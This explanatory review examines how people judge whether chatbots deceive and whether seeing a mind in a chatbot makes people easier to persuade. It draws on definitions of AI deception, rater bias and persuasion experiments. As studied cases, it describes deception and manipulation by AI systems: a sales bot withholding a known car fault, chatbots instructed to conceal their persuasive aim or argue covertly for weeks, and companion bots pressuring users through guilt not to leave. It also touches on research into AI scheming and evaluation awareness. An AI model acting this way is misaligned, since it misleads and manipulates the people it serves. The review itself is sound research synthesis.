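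The sales bot has not lied by the definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, because it stated nothing that its records contradict. The benchmark defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. The test treats a model as believing something if its answers are consistent, then compares that belief with what the model states. Akbulut and colleagues' broader definition, deliberately causing a false belief, would apply if the bot left out the gearbox on purpose.

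Functional definitions of deception do not require intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines an output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of something the system could have known from its training data or prompt, and if a trusting reader who acted on it would help the system carry out its instructions. The buyer's mistake meets the second condition because it helps to sell the car. Whether the bot's reply meets the first depends on whether silence in response to a direct question amounts to saying that nothing is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that a system induce false beliefs systematically, so one omission would not be enough, but the same omission in hundreds of conversations would be.

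The loosest definition doesn't require a goal either. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) borrows the term "banal deception" for false or misleading output that deceives people because of their own biases and the setting in which they read it.

The table applies these definitions to the omission and to two variations on it.

| Definition | Bot knows of the fault and leaves it out | Bot knows of the fault and says the gearbox is fine | Bot has no record of the fault and says the gearbox is fine |
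|---|---|---|---|
| Lying (*The MASK Benchmark*) | No | Yes, if it intends the buyer to believe it | No |
| Deliberately causing a false belief (Akbulut and colleagues) | Only if deliberate | Only if deliberate | No |
| Opposite of available truth, useful for the instructions (*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*) | Only if silence counts as a denial | Yes | No |
| Systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Yes, if it keeps happening | Yes, if it keeps happening | Unclear; the false belief helps sell the car, but by accident |
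| Banal deception (Zhan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some people would answer "no" to any question about whether a chatbot means to deceive. In *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist James Hendler argues that lying requires intention and that AI systems have none, so by that definition they can't lie. A rater who agrees with him and one who thinks chatbots have aims could agree about every fact in a transcript and still label it differently.

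Definitions that require intent have the advantage of separating deception from error. A car dealer needs better records if the bot lacks the gearbox record, but a different bot if it has the record and withholds it. An evaluator can often tell these cases apart by checking what information the bot had, without asking anyone about intent. She can then ask raters whether a buyer would end up with a false belief, which they can answer whatever they think about chatbot minds.

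Experts can also read mental states into a model's outputs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" for describing models as if they had beliefs and goals when the findings often don't justify it. In one of its examples, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether they came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". If specialists infer awareness from correct answers so easily, crowd-workers will probably be as quick to treat a chatbot's false statement as a lie.

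### Whether people think a machine can lie

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 Americans a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist described to some participants as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want company, so he says that she is not in the hotel. In one version she is in her office, and in the other she has just gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he says is accidentally true.

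Participants then said whether Ken had lied and whether he had intended to deceive the guest. The percentages for intent in this table are calculated from Kneer's regression coefficients.

| Share who answered yes | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| He lied (claim false) | 92% | 92% |
| He lied (claim accidentally true) | 75% | 64% |
| He intended to deceive (claim false) | 83% | 85% |
| He intended to deceive (claim accidentally true) | 97% | 78% |

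When the claim was false, participants treated the robot and the human almost identically. They also blamed the two equally. Only the gap between 97% and 78% was significant. Chance may account for some of that gap, because there is no obvious reason to see more intent in a man whose lie fails than in one whose lie succeeds.

The story makes it easy to say that the robot lied. It tells readers that Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" that she is in her office, and that the robot can make its own decisions. A participant who doubts that robots think has to reject the premise or answer as if it were true, much as Lee and Hahn's participants did when a cartoon told them which present Allen wanted. The experiment shows that people will call a machine a liar once they accept that it knows the truth, but it doesn't show how readily they would infer that knowledge from a transcript.

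Kneer mentions related studies with differing results. When people had the option of saying that an AI system had "knowledge" only in scare quotes, most still said that it had knowledge in the proper sense. Yet people who accepted that a machine's painting was art were unwilling to say that the machine had wanted to make a painting. Whether people ascribe intent to a machine therefore seems to depend on what it is doing, and a result about receptionists may not apply to sales bots.

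People can also judge concealment more harshly than a false statement. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read about a robot that either lied about the world, hid a capacity or seemed to have one it lacked. They rated hiding a capacity as the most deceptive. A definition that covers only false statements may therefore exclude conduct that people object to more than lying.

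### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. An engineer who predicts what a car will do from the physics of its parts is taking the physical stance. A driver who expects the car to slow down when she brakes, because it was designed to, is taking the design stance. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that something has beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act on them sensibly. A car buyer who thinks "it wants to sell me this car, so it won't mention faults" is taking the intentional stance towards a sales chatbot. A buyer who thinks "the dealer set it up to close sales" can make the same prediction from the design stance.

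People can take the intentional stance towards something without believing that it has a mind. Freire and colleagues describe the stance as a practical way to explain behaviour and say it implies nothing about what the system really is. A rater might therefore write "it tried to hide the fault" as shorthand. Shevlin distinguishes "shallow" concepts, such as belief and desire, from "deep" ones, which depend more on how a system works inside. Someone who thinks of intent as shallow can sincerely say that a chatbot meant to mislead a buyer while denying that it feels anything.

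*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) tested how people explain a robot's behaviour. In the study, 106 Italians saw 34 short photo stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. For each story, they moved a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. They leaned towards the mechanical explanations but gave many mental ones too. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska) later introduced a measure of how much people differ in their tendency to give mental explanations.

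Chatbots have no face or gestures, so people can judge them only by their words. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) used irony to test whether words alone lead people to attribute intentions to a chatbot. If someone says he ate fried chicken all day and hears "You ate so healthily!", the reply is either a joke or a mistake, and taking it as a joke means attributing an intention to the speaker. Fifty-nine Mandarin speakers read 80 dialogues, half of them ironic. About half of the participants believed that the replies came from a person, and the rest believed that they came from an AI companion. Both groups read the same replies, which the researchers had written in advance.

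| How participants explained ironic replies | From a person | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 of 1,200 (70%) | 634 of 1,160 (55%) |
| Misunderstanding | 177 (15%) | 455 (39%) |
| Politeness | 102 (9%) | 40 (3%) |

Participants most often saw a joke in both cases, but they were more than twice as likely to attribute the reply to a misunderstanding if they thought an AI had produced it. Rao and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found a weaker response to irony in the AI group, which they interpret as less effort to work out an intention. The brain evidence is harder to interpret because, within the AI group, the response was weaker still among people who found AI sincere or trustworthy, and the researchers interpret that difference as easier understanding.

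The irony results suggest that raters in deception evaluations may dismiss some of a chatbot's lies as errors, because a lie, like an ironic remark, is a false statement with a purpose. The results also help explain why Kneer's participants treated the robot like a person. Kneer told them what Ken thought, while readers of the irony dialogues had to work out whether the speaker knew the remark was false.

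Surveys of chatbot users provide only limited evidence about whether people think chatbots mean to deceive. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 22% of American language model users in a national poll from May 2026 have felt manipulated. Those users may have meant by the chatbot, the company behind it or both. Zhan and colleagues asked 220 British and American ChatGPT users who was responsible for its deceptive responses, and 50% blamed its designers, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% users. All had said in a screening survey that they had received deceptive responses, but the most common kinds they reported were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%). Few people would call outdated information a lie, so some respondents may have accepted the word "deceptive" because the survey used it.

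### Equal ability, different thresholds

Two raters can be equally good at telling deceptive transcripts from honest ones and still report very different amounts of deception, if one needs more suspicion than the other before calling a transcript deceptive. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such judgements, separates this threshold from sensitivity, which is how well a rater distinguishes the two kinds of transcript.

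The theory assumes that each transcript makes a rater suspicious to some degree, and that deceptive transcripts raise more suspicion on average. Suspicion is normally distributed within each kind. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the averages, so it is positive for a trusting rater and negative for a suspicious one. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, a rater flags Φ(d′/2 − c) of the deceptive transcripts and Φ(−d′/2 − c) of the honest ones.

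Suppose two groups of raters, both with d′ = 1, read the same 50 deceptive and 50 honest transcripts. The trusting group has c = 0.5, so it flags Φ(0) = 50% of the deceptive transcripts and Φ(−1) = 16% of the honest ones. The suspicious group has c = −0.5, so it flags Φ(1) = 84% of the deceptive transcripts and Φ(0) = 50% of the honest ones.

| Raters | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Measured deception rate | Correct labels |
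|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 25 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 33% | 67% |
| Suspicious | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 67% | 67% |

The measured rate doubles even though the model hasn't changed. Comparing the raters' accuracy wouldn't expose the problem, because both groups label 67 of the 100 transcripts correctly.

Having different groups rate different models could even reverse the comparison between them. Suppose the suspicious group rates a second model, which deceives in only 20 of 100 transcripts. The group flags about 17 of those and 40 of the 80 honest ones, for a measured rate of 57%. The second model deceives less than half as often as the first, but its measured rate is much higher than the one the trusting group gave the first.

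An evaluator can correct for this if she knows what share of honest transcripts her raters flag and what share of deceptive ones. She subtracts the honest share from the measured rate, then divides by the difference between the two shares. For the trusting group this gives (33 − 16) ÷ (50 − 16) = 50%, and for the suspicious group (67 − 50) ÷ (84 − 50) = 50%, which is the true rate. To learn those shares, she has to include some transcripts whose status she already knows. Under a functional definition, she can do this by telling the sales bot about a product fault and checking whether it mentions the fault. If deception requires intent and nobody agrees on whether the bot has any, she has no transcripts whose status is known.

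Mind attribution could affect a rater's threshold, meaning how much evidence she needs before deciding that a chatbot is scheming. Raters who think chatbots have aims may need less evidence, and those who think of them as warm may need more. *The Artificial Personality Model* provides the clearest hint of this, reporting a link between anthropomorphising and seeing an agent as Machiavellian. Participants couldn't tell which versions were designed to be more Machiavellian, so the link seems to reflect a difference in threshold rather than sensitivity.

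Automated raters also have thresholds for calling a statement a lie. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes research in which language models judged whether statements were lies and were substantially biased towards believing them. Telling a model to act as an FBI agent or an undergraduate made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias, so such instructions may be a poor substitute for a varied human panel.

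### What judges of human lies have in common

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined many experiments on how well people detect human lies. Participants classified 54% of statements correctly, identifying 47% of lies as lies and 61% of truths as truths. These figures correspond to a d′ of only about 0.2 and a slight bias toward judging statements true (c = 0.18).

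Thresholds matter even more when sensitivity is this low. If d′ were 0.2 in the example with 100 transcripts, the trusting group would report a deception rate of 31% and the suspicious group 69%, and these rates would almost entirely reflect each group's own caution.

In a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo asked how much judges differ. Some judges in any experiment score higher than others by luck, so they estimated how much variation luck would produce. Across 247 samples, they found almost no real differences in ability. After correcting for luck, the standard deviation in the percentage of lies that judges detected was less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how inclined they were to believe people. Judgments depended most on the speaker, because some people seem credible whether or not they are telling the truth.

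If the same is true of judges of chatbots, an evaluator would gain little by searching for gifted raters and more by measuring how suspicious her raters are. But judges of chatbots may differ more in ability, because nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice with human liars, while experience with chatbots varies widely. Raters can also check some of a chatbot's claims against a document, and only some will. Bond and DePaulo's judges mostly had to rely on how a stranger looked and sounded.

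The 2006 analysis also found that people regard those they interact with as honest. A user who has just chatted with the sales bot may therefore be less suspicious than a rater who reads the conversation afterwards, but this needs testing because the finding may not hold for chatbots.

### Separating the rater from the transcript

To find out where disagreement comes from, an evaluator needs several raters to judge the same transcripts. Suppose Ana and Ben rate how deceptive two replies are on a scale from 0 to 100. The first reply leaves out a fault, and the second tries to make the buyer feel guilty.

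| | Omission | Appeal to guilt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben, more suspicious | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Ben, with different priorities | 80 | 40 | 60 |

If Ben is only more suspicious than Ana, he rates every reply 20 points higher but agrees with her about which is worse. In the other version, his average is the same, but he and Ana disagree about what makes a reply seem deceptive. The first difference depends only on the rater, while the second depends on the combination of rater and transcript. For example, fluent passages made Claude 3 Opus seem more conscious to some of Kang and colleagues' readers and less conscious to others.

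With more raters and transcripts, a statistical model can divide the variance in ratings into components:

total variance = variance between raters + variance between transcripts + variance from their combination + noise

Noise is the variation in ratings when the same person rates the same transcript more than once. If each rater rates each transcript only once, an evaluator can't separate noise from a particular rater's consistent reaction to a particular transcript, so some raters should rate some transcripts twice.

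Evaluators can also use the variance components to decide whether adding raters or transcripts would make a result more precise. Suppose the variance is 100 between raters, 300 between transcripts, and 200 for the rater-transcript combination and noise together. If 10 raters each judge the same 500 transcripts, the variance of the model's average score is 100/10 + 300/500 + 200/5,000 = 10.6, so the standard error is about 3.3 points. Doubling the number of transcripts would reduce it only to 3.2, but doubling the number of raters would reduce it to 2.4. An evaluator who treated the 5,000 ratings as independent would calculate a standard error of √(600/5,000) = 0.35 points, nearly ten times too small.

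Rao and colleagues used models of this kind, which let the rate of "irony" answers vary by participant and by dialogue. But each participant read replies only from a person or only from an AI, so the study can't show whether some people were more reluctant than others to see intent in the AI. An experiment in which every participant judged both kinds of reply could show this.

### Judges in the Turing test

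People who try to tell a chatbot from a human are also raters, and researchers can check their answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) had 50 people each read 50 conversations from an earlier Turing test and decide whether the "witness" in each was a human or an AI. The AI witnesses were GPT-4o, which was instructed to pass as human, and ELIZA.

The readers were right 60% of the time. They identified 73% of the humans and 53% of the AI witnesses, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 and a tendency to answer "human" (c = 0.27). As with Bond and DePaulo's judges, their judgments depended heavily on who was speaking. ELIZA passed as human 12% of the time, but a version of GPT-4o that wrote informally and made spelling mistakes passed as human 84% of the time, more often than the readers recognised the real humans.

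None of the characteristics that Rathi and colleagues measured predicted a reader's accuracy. These included knowledge of language models, experience with them, feelings about them and beliefs about how intelligent they are. However, 50 readers are too few to rule out modest effects. Readers who thought highly of language models might also have answered "AI" more or less often than others without being more accurate. The published analysis doesn't test for this, but someone could do so with the public data.

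An earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), did find that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. Its participants were visitors to a public website, who probably vary more in knowledge than the university population that Rathi and colleagues recruited from. That variation makes a relationship between knowledge and accuracy easier to detect.

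These results can't replace research on deception ratings, because a Turing-test judge decides whether the witness is human, not whether it has a mind. Someone who believes chatbots have rich inner lives and someone who believes they have none can both notice that a reply is too polite to be human, but they might well disagree about whether the sales bot hid the gearbox on purpose.

Who the judges are can still affect how often they agree, even about humanness. In the 2025 study, readers agreed 68% of the time with the person who had held the conversation. In an earlier version of the experiment, which drew the two groups from different populations, they agreed only 55% of the time.

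## Whether seeing a mind makes a person easier to sway

Raters judge a chatbot's words from outside the conversation. Researchers worry more about targets, the people whose beliefs or behaviour the chatbot is trying to change, and about targets who see a mind in it most of all. Contributors to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warn that people who attribute mental states to AI may rely too much on its advice and emotional support. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), a review, goes further and links the illusion of a conscious chatbot to trust in its answers, and then to manipulation. Spelled out, the argument runs:

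1. People differ in how much of a mind they attribute to a chatbot.
2. People who attribute more of a mind to it trust it more.
3. People who trust it more are easier to persuade or deceive.
4. So people who attribute the most mind to it are most at risk.

People clearly differ. The other two premises are harder to assess because "mind" can mean intelligence, experience or intent, and "trust" can mean what people say or what they do.

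### Taking ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's 2025 study tests the argument most directly. The 410 participants rated ChatGPT's mind and took a 40-question quiz, with questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their answer. The advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. The advice differed from the participants' answers on 39% of questions, and they switched on 58% of those.

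If the argument is right, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious should have switched more often. Colombatto and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between consciousness ratings and switching. In their Bayesian analysis, the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. They didn't establish that the correlation is negative. The negative correlation they found was barely significant (p = .043), and they recruited more than the planned 200 participants when the early results were inconclusive, which makes a borderline p-value less trustworthy.

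People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience, meaning feelings, took its advice less often. Among people who credited it with almost no feelings, each extra 10 points of intelligence went with about 3 percentage points more switching. The published coefficient for experience, −1.04, seems to describe someone who thinks ChatGPT has no intelligence. At the average intelligence rating of 59, the coefficient would be smaller, roughly −1.04 + 0.01 × 59 = −0.45, or 4.5 percentage points less switching for each extra 10 points of experience.

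Consciousness ratings rose with both experience and intelligence, so the two relationships may largely have cancelled out. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take memory and knowledge as signs of accuracy, but suspect that an emotional machine would be volatile or biased. That explanation would make sense for a quiz about populations, where an adviser doesn't need to be sensitive.

### Why stated trust and behaviour diverge

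At the end of the study, participants also said how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice. Here the argument does much better.

| Correlation with | Consciousness rating | Switching to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Stated trust in its advice on the quiz | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Switching to ChatGPT's answer | −0.10 | – |

People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more, and people who said they trusted it more took more of its advice. Yet people who saw more consciousness in it did not take more of its advice. This is possible because two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. Consciousness ratings correlated with trust at 0.25, and trust correlated with taking advice at 0.41, so the correlation between consciousness ratings and taking advice could be anywhere from −0.78 to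 0.99. If general trust were the only thing connecting them, it should be about 0.25 × 0.41 = 0.10. Something else about these people, perhaps their view of ChatGPT's feelings, must have lowered it.

Several things could explain why people's statements didn't match their behaviour. Trusting ChatGPT's advice "in general" covers subjects far from the quiz, such as recipes and breakups, and trust on the quiz was already much less strongly linked to ratings of consciousness. Some people also tend to choose high ratings on any scale, which would make their ratings of consciousness and trust rise together without affecting their quiz answers. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may express trust but act more cautiously, and cite earlier research in which humanlike features affected stated trust more than behaviour.

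Two other experiments also suggest that trust accompanies persuasion, but they don't show that trust causes it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), 407 people considered a fictional problem while an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. Those who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded and relied on it more. But making the assistant warmer had no detectable effect through trust, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more without trusting it more.

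In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots that asked for charitable donations. People's perceptions of a chatbot's trustworthiness and competence predicted their donation decisions. Yet people tended to give more after talking to a pessimistic chatbot than an optimistic one, even though they found the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and less competent. They also felt worse after talking to the pessimistic ones, so perhaps a gloomy appeal prompts people to give even as it lowers their opinion of the chatbot.

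### What a quiz about countries leaves out

The advice-taking experiment is good evidence against a general rule that people who think a chatbot is conscious will do what it suggests. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation, because advice such as "ChatGPT's choice: Germany" contains no argument, appeal to guilt or reassurance. Participants also had no conversation or relationship with the chatbot, and nothing to lose by ignoring it.

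The quiz can't be used to distinguish sensible trust from gullibility either, because the advice was about as accurate as the participants. Someone who always followed it would have scored about the same as someone who never did. Each person disagreed with ChatGPT on only about 15 questions, so individual switching rates are imprecise, which tends to make any correlation with them look smaller.

Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that feelings may matter more than intelligence for advice about relationships or mental health. For example, a woman deciding whether to leave her husband may give more weight to a chatbot's advice if she thinks it knows what heartbreak is like.

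### Knowing what the chatbot is after

The 20 mental states in that study did not include intending to influence the user. Someone who thinks a chatbot has this intention sees more of a mind in it, in one sense, but also has a reason to be more careful.

Psychologists and marketing researchers use the term "persuasion knowledge" for the recognition that someone is trying to persuade you. The idea comes from a model Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. A shopper who thinks a salesman's compliment is a sales tactic hears it differently from one who thinks he is being friendly. Once people recognise an attempt at persuasion, they may look for flaws in the argument or discount it. A warning should therefore work best when it contains something they hadn't already worked out.

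Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a warning on 1,500 UK adults from Prolific. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chatted about it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The conversation was supposedly outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot was told to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

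The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants saw one of three things:

| Before and during the chat | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label stating that the partner was an AI | 13.1 points |
| The AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for people's initial views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction. This is probably because people recognised the AI without the label, since 98% of the unlabelled group also said afterwards that they had talked to one.

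Disclosing the aim roughly halved the shift. People who read the disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge than those who saw only the AI label. They also silently argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so they hadn't simply given up on the conversation.

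Awareness is a matter of degree, and many people in the unlabelled group must have had some idea that a campaign's chatbot was meant to persuade them. The group averaged about 4.6 on the measure of persuasion knowledge, above the neutral 4, and its policy ratings still shifted by 12.6 points. Persuasion knowledge may explain why the disclosure reduced the shift, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured it after the second policy rating, so they can't show that it was the cause.

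The disclosure also showed participants the chatbot's actual instructions, including that it was supposed to hide its purpose, and this concealment, rather than the aim itself, may have put them off. Participants could also take Dennett's design stance, reading that the chatbot's "goal" was to change their opinion and thinking only of the campaign that had set it up, without believing that the chatbot had a mind. The experiment shows what happens when people learn of a persuasive aim, but not whether people who readily ascribe aims to chatbots are harder to persuade in general.

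The kind of aim people attribute to a chatbot probably matters too. People who believe it wants to sell them a car have reason to doubt it, but they have reason to listen if they believe it wants what is best for them, even though both beliefs attribute an intent to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only an aim that people had reason to resent.

Suspected bias has a similar effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who had read no warning. Others had first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one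 of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop, and they wrote more and argued more.

This experiment gives some support to the idea that trust makes people easier to persuade, because the warning lowered both trust and persuasion. But the warning lowered general trust in AI by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and persuasion by more than a fifth of one. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no evidence that the warning worked differently on people who had trusted AI more beforehand.

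People can be swayed by a chatbot that is openly trying to persuade them, and hiding the attempt doesn't guarantee a large effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people recruited to use a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other users by 0.36, about ten times as much. However, the open conversation was entirely about basic income, while the secretive chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise it. Because the amount of argument differed as well as the openness, these results don't contradict those of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

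### Believing that the partner is human

Almost everyone attributes a full mind to other people. If seeing a mind made people much easier to sway, the same message should persuade them more when they believe a human, rather than a chatbot, wrote it. This is a useful test because researchers can randomly assign people to either belief, though it doesn't directly test the effect of attributing a mind to a known chatbot.

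In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o talked with 955 people and argued against a conspiracy theory or other dubious belief that each of them held. It was presented to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". People's confidence in their beliefs fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert groups. A more humanlike conversational style made no significant difference either. Only 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

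Written messages gave a similar result. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written arguments moved readers' views of policies by nearly 10 points on average. Labelling the author as human rather than AI added about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. About two thirds debated a pandemic conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest, the comparison group, chatted with it about an unrelated topic. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew their partner was an AI and by about 13 among those who believed it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

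That gap is probably too large. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving 182 in the human-label group. The excluded people may also have been harder to persuade. If none of them had changed their minds, the average fall in the full group would have been 182 × 13 ÷ 269 = 8.8 points, not reliably different from the 7-point fall among people who knew they were talking to an AI. If the excluded people had also moved by 7 points, the average fall in the full group would have been about 11 points.

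Participants who believed their partner was human also thought that partner was more neutral, and this statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. Partners believed to be human may have been more persuasive because they seemed to have less of an agenda, which would fit the results on disclosed aims and political bias.

Ballot and colleagues also asked the people who knew their partner was an AI whether it had acted intentionally and could have chosen to reply differently. The correlation between their answers and how much they changed their minds was 0.02. With 185 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.16, but a strong link is unlikely. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether seeing a mind in a known chatbot makes people easier to persuade, although the questions covered choice and intention, not feelings.

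*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite pattern. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or one another, and those who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with that opponent afterwards. But they made this guess after the debate. They may have found it easier to concede a point to a machine, or they may have guessed that their opponent was a machine because the arguments were unusually good. Salvi and colleagues stress that they can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right.

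### Humanlike chatbots and donations

Designers can also make a chatbot more humanlike, while people still know it is a chatbot, and see whether they give it more money. Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Will you donate money to a chatbot?*, had 76 students talk to a chatbot on the website of an animal charity. Some students saw a chatbot with an avatar that introduced itself as Benji and claimed to have worked at the charity for two years, while others saw one with no name or history. A researcher in another room typed the replies from a script.

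Benji raised no more money, but this is weak evidence that human likeness doesn't matter. Students could give up to $10 of a possible raffle prize, and 82% offered all of it, which left little room for donations to rise. Benji also didn't significantly change how humanlike or machinelike the chatbot seemed, so the experiment can't show how seeing more of a mind affects donations.

Genç and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which chatbots that people took for humans received more donations. Mistaking a chatbot for a human is different from seeing a mind in something known to be a chatbot. A donor who thinks a person is asking may fear that person's disapproval, which she has less reason to fear from something she knows is a program.

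### Whether some people are easy to persuade about anything

People who see minds in chatbots might be easier to persuade even if seeing a mind has no effect on how easily they are persuaded. This would happen if people who are easily persuaded by anyone also tended to see minds in chatbots.

*A Persuadable Type?* (Nai, Schemeil and Valli, 2023) looked for people who are easily persuaded among 1,199 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for paid tasks. Participants gave their views on free trade and on slowing the economy to fight climate change, then read a counterargument to each view, supposedly from an unbiased expert report. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the counterargument and nearly half didn't move.

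Personality predicted little about who was persuaded. More conscientious people were slightly less likely to be persuaded. More narcissistic people were slightly more likely to be, although Nai and colleagues had expected them to resist. Among people whose views changed at all, extraverts switched sides completely more often and agreeable people less often. Openness and emotional stability made no clear difference.

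These results give little reason to think that some people are easy to persuade in general, but they don't rule it out. A ten-question personality test might miss whatever makes someone easy to persuade. Nai and colleagues also pooled the two issues in their main analysis, so it doesn't show whether the same people changed their views on both. Because personality is only weakly and inconsistently linked to mind attribution, it is unlikely to create a strong connection between attribution and persuasion.

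### When the chatbot is a companion

The idea that people are easier to sway when they see a mind in a chatbot is most plausible for companion apps. Their users talk about personal matters, often for months, and may care what the chatbot thinks of them.

The advice-taking study hints that people who see a mind in a chatbot are harder to sway. People who used companion apps such as Replika more often rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took less of its advice. Using such apps several times a day, compared with never using them, was associated with about 16 percentage points less switching (7 × 2.33), after adjustment for the use of other chatbots and digital assistants. However, ChatGPT was not these people's companion, and they may take Replika's advice on personal matters such as marriage even if they ignore ChatGPT's advice on topics such as Colombia.

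Guingrich and Graziano's experiment did use a companion chatbot, Replika, but the link they found between anthropomorphising it and its social benefits relies on participants' self-reports. The experiment also didn't use Replika to try to change a particular belief or decision, so it can't show who was easier to sway.

Companion chatbots may also influence people without gaining their trust. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. In some conditions, the chatbot replied that they were leaving too soon, or that it existed only for them and needed them to stay. The researchers asked participants how the reply made them feel.

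A user who believes that a chatbot will suffer if she leaves has a reason to stay, even if she doesn't trust it to get facts right. Attributing experience to a chatbot could make people easier to manipulate through guilt or pity while making them less likely to take its factual advice. To test the effect on guilt and pity, researchers would have to measure how much feeling each person attributes to a companion chatbot before it makes an emotional appeal to stay, then see who stays. They would also need to compare the appeal with an ordinary goodbye, because people who attribute feelings to a chatbot may enjoy talking to it more and stay longer anyway.

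### Which attributions matter

The evidence suggests that whether attributing a mind to a chatbot makes a person easier to sway depends on which part of a mind they attribute to it. The common argument that mind attribution makes people more vulnerable doesn't distinguish between these parts.

| What a person attributes to the chatbot | Apparent effect on susceptibility | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Raises it | Correlation with advice-taking on a factual quiz |
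| Experience | Lowers it slightly for factual advice; unknown for emotional appeals | Same quiz |
| Consciousness | Does not raise it for factual advice | Same quiz; strong evidence against a positive link |
| Intentional action and choice | No link found | Correlation among 185 people debating a conspiracy theory |
| An aim to persuade | Lowers it by about half | Randomised disclosure, which also revealed the chatbot's instructions |
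| Being human | Little or none in two experiments, higher in a third | Randomised labels |

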